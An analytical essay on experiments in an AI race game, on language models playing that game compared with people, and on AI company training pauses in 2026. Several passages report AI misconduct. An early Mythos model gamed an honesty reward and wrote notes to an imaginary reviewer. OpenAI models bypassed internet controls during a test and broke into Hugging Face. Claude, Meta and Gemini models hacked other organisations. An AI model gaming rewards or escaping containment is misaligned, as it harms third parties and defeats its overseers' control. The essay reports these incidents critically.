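| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A player can win the whole prize from a rival that always plays Safe with a single unsafe round, which adds only a 10 per cent chance of a setback even at the highest risk level. A rival that copies the player's last move removes most of this temptation, because it draws level again unless the unsafe round is the last. At the maximum risk level of 90 per cent, the player can expect 54 units instead of 59.

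Players tended to copy their opponent's last choice. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe as when the opponent had just chosen Safe. This is the most encouraging result here for a developer considering a pause, because it suggests that people often answer restraint with restraint when they can see it at once. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their planned tests had failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one player's choice caused the other's.

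The evidence for the effect in the study's title is less secure. After a round in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. A simpler version showed no clear effect of position. These results are too weak to conclude that laggards can't be expected to answer a pause.

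### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, repeated the race in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) with seven language models as players and the same three risk levels. In the first five rounds, the three Gemini models chose Unsafe between 73 and 83 per cent of the time. The table compares the other four with people. Its last column shows how much the opponent's previous move contributed to a statistical prediction of the player's next one, relative to four other facts about the race.

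| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |

GPT-5.4-nano hardly reacted to its opponent, although its average behaviour was similar to people's, so a researcher who used it to study pauses would conclude that rivals ignore them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the opponent's last move about as much weight as people did, but it chose Unsafe less than half as often. The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading because the model played against itself and chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk, so the opponent's last move mainly reflected the risk level.

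The models' play was also much less varied than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play. People produced all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two. A rival company's leaders may be cautious, aggressive or quick to retaliate, and running one model many times won't reproduce that range.

When Pham and colleagues changed the instructions to describe the company's executive as the most willing to take risks instead of the least, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore get almost any response to a pause from a model by describing the executive differently. Among people, measured risk tolerance was almost unrelated to unsafe play.

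Pham and colleagues also question whether models understand the game at all. In their main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time. That model is small and old and wasn't one of the seven, so its failures are weak evidence about Claude Opus 5. The differences between the stronger models are a better reason not to treat any of them as a stand-in for human decision makers.

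### Pauses and shared accidents

None of these experiments includes a public pause in a race whose accidents harm everyone. In the AI race game, a setback hurts only the winner, so a player that chooses Safe protects only itself, and the choice doesn't show its rival whether it is committed to restraint. Players can't announce a pause or promise to keep it. They also see each other's moves after every round, so there is no detection lag. Fernández Domingos and Han leave coordinated slowdowns to future work. In the signalling experiments, receivers judge whether someone else will fight, and their own conduct creates no danger.

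A modified version of the race could fill much of this gap. A setback would wipe out both players' earnings, and half the players, chosen at random, would be the committed type, with a secret bonus for finishing without a setback. Each player could announce a pause, and the experimenter would pay the player's rival for accurately estimating the chance that the player had the bonus. The change in that estimate after a pause would show how strongly people treat pausing as evidence of commitment, and the experimenter could compare it with how often each type actually paused. Delaying the news of a stop by a few rounds would test the prediction in *Racing to Ruin* that faster news can sometimes break up a joint halt.

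## What have the AI company pauses of 2026 revealed?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each halted or delayed some of their work in a race whose accidents could harm everyone. Experimenters have not yet reproduced this situation. Nobody controlled the conditions, and the companies chose what to disclose, but the dates and documents give a fair idea of what each company gave up and what its rivals did next.

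At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both spoke favourably of a pause that every competitor would join. In February, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety rules, a unilateral commitment to pause training if its models became more powerful than it could control. The table lists the main actions that followed.

| Act | What the company gave up | Was it ahead? | Who could check | What it gained | What rivals did |
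|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos, February to June | Sales and part of its lead | Yes, by its own account | Selected partners could test the model but not the motive | Goodwill among security chiefs | OpenAI told investors that a chip shortage might explain it |
| OpenAI pauses some training, summer | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run | Perhaps | Outside groups studied the accident behind it | Time to repair its safeguards | Anthropic paused some training after finding accidents of its own |
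| Anthropic pauses some training environments, August | Several weeks of its riskier training | Probably not | Nobody at the time | Time to install monitoring | No visible response |
| Amodei calls for slower development, 12 September | Some secrecy, by admitting evaluators | Probably not | The evaluators | Publicity | The heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed, and OpenAI later admitted evaluators |
| OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Sales | Probably not | Customers could see that the model was missing | Time to reduce unauthorised behaviour | No visible response |
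| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | At least six weeks on its next model | Probably, in released models | No outsider had confirmed it by early December | Publicity and time for security work | No matching delay by early December |

The entries on who was ahead are the least certain. Those for Mythos depend on Amodei's word. Those for later months follow thezvi, who thought Anthropic struggled against OpenAI from July to September and again had the best model on the market after releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Both judgements concern released models, and a company's unreleased models may rank differently.

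### Restraint that rivals couldn't see

Anthropic's largest sacrifice of the year was probably holding back Mythos, which by Amodei's estimate lost it much of its lead. But Anthropic did not announce the model until April, so for about the first two months its rivals had no announcement to interpret. They did not learn Amodei's estimate until October.

The limited release also had commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's work with a closed group of industry partners was likely to please large customers, because security chiefs value such collaboration. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security start-up Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worry about misuse but suspected the company also had other motives. Tech Trenches reported that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

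Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes several smaller steps the company took that spring without telling anyone outside it. In February its engineers threw away three days of training on an early version of Mythos because the model had begun to write notes to an imaginary reviewer and to game a reward meant to make it honest. In April the company imposed a freeze of about a month on all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model learns by trial and error. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming its previous work.

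A company that cared only about publicity is unlikely to have waited months to claim credit for all this. But the delay also weakens the evidence, because restraint had become popular by the end of August, and a company could by then look back and choose its most creditable decisions to disclose. A rival reading the list can't see the occasions when Anthropic considered slowing down but carried on.

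### How one accident led to two pauses

In July, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI announced these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). At that point its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either.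 It did give a figure for its new monitoring, a lasting expense, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

Part of this restraint followed from a rule that OpenAI had published in 2023. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next major model. Its Preparedness Framework then required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. So a promise made years earlier constrained the company when keeping it was expensive. But OpenAI judged its own compliance, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how quickly the company was satisfied. The large run restarted on 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level, judged its own safeguards sufficient and planned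 a release soon.

Anthropic paused some of its training in the same weeks, but the order of events suggests that it was reacting to its own incidents rather than making the matching response that theorists hope for. OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Its staff went through 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July, and a further incident came to light on 4 August. It then paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and at the end of August some were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring.

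Anthropic therefore seems to have stopped because of what it learned about its own models, whatever it thought of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's accident report did more to bring about Anthropic's pause than OpenAI's own pause did, since Anthropic had begun its search weeks before OpenAI announced any pause. A rival that builds similar systems can act on a warning without trusting the company that gives it, but the warning has to be hard to doubt. In this case, the victim had independently detected the intrusion.

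Some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had asked the US government to help build a way of slowing frontier development if necessary. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes a commentator known as Roon, who called the pauses a possible success for the letter and hoped that next time companies would slow down before losing control of anything. The letter may have made a pause easier to announce, but it can't explain why each company halted the particular kinds of work that had just gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

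Meta disclosed on 5 August that its model had hacked another company during a test. On 18 September, Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but only after a newspaper asked. Neither Meta nor Google announced a pause in training or visibly slowed its work, although similar accidents led two other companies to publicly stop some of theirs.

### A call to slow down, and what came after it

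In his September essay, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger. He had thought differently in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of stronger ones. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and Anthropic took only the first of the essay's three steps on its own, by admitting embedded evaluators. The second step, common limits on speed, depended on other companies and on government support, and the third depended on other countries.

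This fits the distinction Anthropic had drawn two weeks earlier between pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which means rules that stop everyone from cutting corners. Rivals answered the call mainly with statements about pacing across the field. OpenAI copied the one step Anthropic had taken alone, but gave its evaluators narrower access than it had promised. Neither company's agreement to the principle changed any publicly visible schedule, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

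OpenAI's next halt came on 28 September, when it stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU attributes this delayed release to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers and to the company's wish to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Because the delay came sixteen days after Amodei's call, an observer might instead take it for a response to him. Sam Altman also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, calling it "ill-advised" while worries about AI safety were so prominent, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). Postponing a share sale doesn't slow research, and a company that had just had a serious accident might have struggled to get a good price anyway.

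### The October and November delays are probably the same

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October, disclosing that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining its next base model by over a month to better protect its model weights from theft. It warned investors that such delays could hold back revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes the delay as a pause after which training would continue, as if a run had been under way, but the passage Tech Trenches quotes from the filing describes a run that had not started.

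Five weeks later Amodei announced that pretraining of the company's next model had moved from November to January. Tech Trenches treats the two statements as describing one delay, an inference that the details support. Both statements concern the start of pretraining for a new frontier model, both mention the theft of weights, and six weeks is consistent with a delay of more than a month. The wording also fits, because a run due to begin in November would not have started by 26 October. Two separate delays would have totalled more than ten weeks, and Amodei, who wanted readers to see the sacrifice as large, would have had good reason to give that larger number.

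If the prospectus and the essay described the same delay, an observer should count it only once. A rival that read the prospectus carefully had most of the evidence in October. The November essay added the minimum length, the January date, the transfer of more than 100 further employees to safety projects, and a second purpose, improving alignment. Time spent on alignment is a better sign of restraint than time spent on security, because any company would want to protect its most valuable property from theft. Perhaps the company added the second purpose during the five weeks between the two documents, or perhaps it had told investors only about the purpose they would prefer.

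The October date is also relevant to the charge that the delay was a publicity stunt. Anthropic made the decision before its shares began trading on 19 November and first disclosed it in a 335-page filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that nearly a third of the filing dealt with risks. Securities law gives companies strong reasons to disclose risks, so the disclosure doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding publicity. But the timing and form of the disclosure make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay for the November headlines, though it could still have chosen when to publicise it.

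### How much six weeks cost

The Associated Press reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese ones by more than six to twelve months. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between a ninth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese competitor. These fractions are upper limits, since other research can make up some of the lost time.

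Money probably doesn't explain the delay. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, and raised another $81 billion in November. The delay probably saved it little, because it has committed to paying cloud providers around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of those contracts. Unlike a state that stops paying for weapons tests when it pauses them, Anthropic has to pay for its chips whether or not it trains on them. This gives it a strong incentive to find other work for idle chips.

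The claim that Anthropic was hiding a setback also looks weaker than it did at the time. In thezvi's view, Anthropic again had the best model on the market by early November, though OpenAI had yet to release its next version. Anthropic could still have had trouble with the new run, which nobody outside the company has seen, since leading with the models it sells doesn't show that it is ahead on the one it is about to train.

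Among other criticisms, Tech Trenches correctly notes that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 arrived on time, on 9 November, ten days before the shares were listed. But a rival could learn almost nothing about the delay from those releases, because pretraining comes first and a run that slips in November affects products due months later. A committed company and a cynical one would both have released finished models that autumn.

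The critic's comparison with Mythos is more telling. Anthropic held that model back for four months, which led to one defensive post on X, long after the event. A six-week delay came with a legislative programme and worldwide coverage. If companies publicised delays in proportion to the sacrifice, the Mythos delay would have been publicised more. The simplest explanation is that the announcement of the six-week delay was meant to win support for a law, and the post about Mythos was not.

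That law shows how much longer Anthropic would wait if others had to wait too. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build the next one. Its own wait is 14 days, between about a sixth and a quarter as long. A company that fears an accident but also fears losing the race would choose a short wait for itself and a long one for everyone. So would a company that expects a long wait to hurt its poorer competitors more. The gap measures how much ground Anthropic thinks it can give up by going first, and either kind of company could have chosen it.

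Anthropic's hold on the general release of new models is a further sacrifice. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models inside and outside the company, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Outsiders can observe a withheld model more easily than a date in a training calendar, and Anthropic's customers will notice if strong new models stay off the market for months while rivals sell theirs.

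### What the share price can tell

Two reports of the market's reaction on 30 November give different figures, both correct, because they describe different times of the day. Tech Trenches reported a rise of about 7 per cent in Anthropic's shares, and the Associated Press reported 15.9 per cent.

| Time on 30 November | Price | Change from the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Previous close | $91.88 | |
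| Opening | $96.62 | 5.2% |
| Later trade | $98.85 | 7.6% |
| Close | $106.45 | 15.9% |

The first three prices come from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* and the last from the Associated Press. Just over half of the day's gain came after the $98.85 trade. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains that funds that copy the indexes have to buy the stock when it is added. These funds tend to buy near the close, so they probably caused some of the late rise, though nobody can say how much.

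The shares were already swinging widely. They fell to $73.85 on 25 November and had risen 24 per cent from that low before Amodei published anything. They closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

Tech Trenches concedes that index buying clouds the picture but still concludes that the market did not see six weeks as a cost. That conclusion is too strong, because the shares might have risen more without the delay. And if the delay was the one in the prospectus, investors had known about it since October, and buyers in the share sale had already allowed for it when they paid $83. The price on 30 November could then reflect only what was new in the essay. The rise does show that investors didn't obviously punish the company for announcing restraint. A rival wondering whether shareholders would force an early restart might find that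 mildly reassuring.

### Praise, agreement and matching

A rival matches a pause when it delays work that it would otherwise have done. Praising the pause, endorsing the principle behind it or proposing rules of its own requires a much smaller sacrifice. In the record of 2026, rivals often expressed agreement with pauses but hardly ever matched them.

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches notes that the post gives no threshold, timetable or enforcement body. Because it came out the same day, OpenAI had probably prepared it before knowing about Anthropic's essay, so it is weak evidence of how OpenAI responds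 to a rival's restraint. The commitment also doesn't limit the pace of current work, so a company could race towards superintelligence and still keep it until the last moment.

Google has taken part mainly through its people. Employees of Google DeepMind signed the open letter, and in July Hassabis proposed that frontier models should have to pass a testing gate. Google announced no halt in the months that followed. This is consistent with the condition Hassabis had set at Davos, because nobody had assured him that every competitor would pause.

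By 5 December no other frontier company had announced a delay to match Anthropic's, but five days is too short to conclude much from this. A rival that wanted to respond would need to decide which run to postpone, and might not have one due to start. It might also slow down without saying so. The earlier cases are more informative because rivals had months to respond. None gave up sales of a finished model merely because Anthropic had. OpenAI did at first restrict Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, much as Anthropic had restricted Mythos, but it did so under its own rules and after judging its own model dangerous.

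The US government has backed testing and voluntary safeguards more than a slower pace. In August the Trump administration was developing a process to evaluate models before release, and OpenAI told it in advance about Astra's delay. Several companies, including Anthropic, later signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models. Amodei credits the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with recommending embedded evaluators and similar steps across the industry. But Scripps News points out that his November proposals go further than the companies' agreement by calling for compulsory testing and limits on AI systems that improve themselves. The government has given companies reasons to be more open, but it has not removed their main reason for racing, the risk that a company that slows down alone may lose.

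The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. China has not officially responded to Anthropic's delay. A commentary on a Fudan University website, which gives its author's view and not Beijing's, suggests how a sceptical Chinese reader might see the company. It notes that Anthropic built versions of Claude for national security work and won a US defence contract in 2025, and it describes the company's limits on military use as a "carefully constructed protective layer" around those ties.

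Anthropic has done little to persuade such a reader. In the essay announcing the delay, it also insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first and supports three bills intended to restrain China's progress. An American rival may infer from the delay that Anthropic would accept a slower race, but a Chinese rival would learn from the same essay that Anthropic wants its side to win and thinks America can slow down because it is ahead. A company can be committed to restraint and also resolved to race, and Anthropic expressed both to different audiences in one document.

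### How February changed the value of later promises

In February, Anthropic removed a commitment of the kind that ties hands. It had promised to stop if capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic explains the change in the new version of the policy, arguing that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others continued without them, "that could result in a world that is less safe".

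Several models of dangerous races support this argument. In them, a competitor that pauses alone removes little of the danger, because a less careful rival may win instead. The argument also agrees with what Amodei had said at Davos a month earlier. Someone who sincerely wants to avoid a disaster could therefore have made the same change. But the argument was just as good when Anthropic made the promise, since it had rivals then too. A rule doesn't bind a company that rewrites it as soon as the rule might apply.

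Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival put the chance that Anthropic keeps costly promises at 60 per cent before the reversal. Suppose it also thought that a company that keeps such promises would drop such a rule with probability 30 per cent, and any other company with probability 80 per cent. After the reversal, its estimate should fall to 36 per cent. If it then decides that a company that keeps its promises was twice as likely to delay a training run as one that doesn't, the November delay raises the estimate to 53 per cent. A sacrifice the company has actually made can repair some of the damage, and more than a new promise would, because the company has shown that it will withdraw promises.

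By Amodei's account, Anthropic began to hold back Mythos in February, the same month it dropped the pledge. Rivals could see that it had broken its promise but not that it was withholding the model, so they would have trusted the company less just as it began its most expensive act of restraint. If Amodei's account is accurate, Anthropic's published promises were a poor guide to its behaviour, both when it made the pledge and when it dropped it.

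Anthropic's later statements have not made its position clearer. In June the company published an essay that, according to Axios, called for a global pause in AI development, but in November Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress. The bill would let the government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The law that Amodei outlined six weeks later would let regulators block training much more readily. The company may simply have become more worried. Tech Trenches considers the draft more trustworthy than the essay because Anthropic wrote the draft for lawmakers.

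The prospectus raised the same doubt. thezvi concluded from it that Anthropic would admit evaluators but would not slow the frontier on its own, and that its business plan relied on using AI to build better AI. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. But thezvi also thought the prospectus played down how much Anthropic would really give up for safety, since investors don't want to hear about it. The November delay gives this second view some support, because Anthropic made a unilateral sacrifice just after describing itself as unwilling to make large ones. But perhaps six weeks was a small enough sacrifice to be consistent with the prospectus too.

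In the November essay, Amodei made a promise very similar to the one his company had withdrawn. He believes that AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The old pledge depended on what a model could do, which outsiders could in principle test, while the new one depends on what the company's leaders believe. Rivals can't plan around it because only the company can judge whether its condition has been met. thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why the company would notice and stop if he turned out to be wrong.

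thezvi would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company took part. At Davos he seemed to lean towards yes. The November essay gives some reasons against a pause that would no longer apply if everyone joined, such as the danger of letting authoritarian states win, and others that still would, such as the benefits of AI. He would risk little by saying yes, so it wouldn't prove much about his commitment. But rivals would at least learn from his answer whether he had refused only to stop alone or to stop under any conditions.
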